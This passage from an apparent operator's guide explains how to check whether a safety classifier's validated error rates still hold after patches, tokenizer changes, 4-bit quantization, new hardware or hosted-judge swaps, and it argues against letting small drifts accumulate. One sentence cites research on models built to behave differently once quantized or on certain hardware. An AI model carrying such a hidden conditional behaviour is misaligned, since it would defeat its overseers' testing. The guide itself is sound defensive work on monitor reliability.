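Some patches, such as a fix to how a serving engine checks passwords, don't touch the code that turns text into a verdict. They may still affect scores indirectly, for example by installing a package that causes a numerical library to choose a different kernel. The operator therefore confirms that the model files, tokenizer files and numerical libraries have the same hashes as before, then scores a few thousand saved messages again. In a deterministic environment, every score should match exactly. Otherwise, the differences should be no larger than after an ordinary restart. If the check succeeds, the old safety result still holds, and the operator notes the patch in the record.

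After a tokenizer update, the old result still holds for messages whose token IDs stay the same, provided that the classifier's arithmetic has not changed. For the other messages, the operator compares the classifier's verdicts before and after the update. If 12,000 messages get new token IDs, most of them in Japanese, and 300 verdicts change, the operator's published error rate for Japanese should not be relied on until people have labelled enough Japanese messages to measure it again. The English rate can still be used if few or no English messages were among the 12,000.

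After a move to 4 bits, the whole safety result no longer holds, because rounding affects weights throughout the network and no group of messages is exempt. The operator needs to run a full test, with labelled messages in several styles and harmless controls, and choose the threshold again. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy in Kaya's study shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. That study tested three small chat models, so an operator would still have to compare an 8-bit guard model with its original. Research cited by Kaya and by Pape and colleagues also shows that people can build models to behave differently once quantized or on particular hardware.

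Many other changes fall between the password patch and the move to 4 bits:

| Change | What to check first | When to run a full test |
|---|---|---|
| New model of GPU | Scores and verdicts on saved messages, including borderline ones | If there are more flips than after a restart, or most go one way |
| New serving engine | Token numbers and every setting, then scores | If differences larger than rounding remain once the settings match |
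| Larger batches | Verdicts at the heaviest expected load | If flips increase with load |
| New model behind a hosted judge's name | Labels on saved replies | Always |

An operator should write these rules down before an update arrives, as the FDA suggests for medical devices. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to call a change minor because a full test would be inconvenient. If nobody can tell what an update affects, the operator should treat it as the most serious kind it could be.

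Small changes can also add up. If six updates each lower a classifier's catch rate by half a percentage point, each one stays within a 1-point limit, but together they lower the rate by 3 points. The operator should compare each new version with the last fully tested version as well as the one it replaces.
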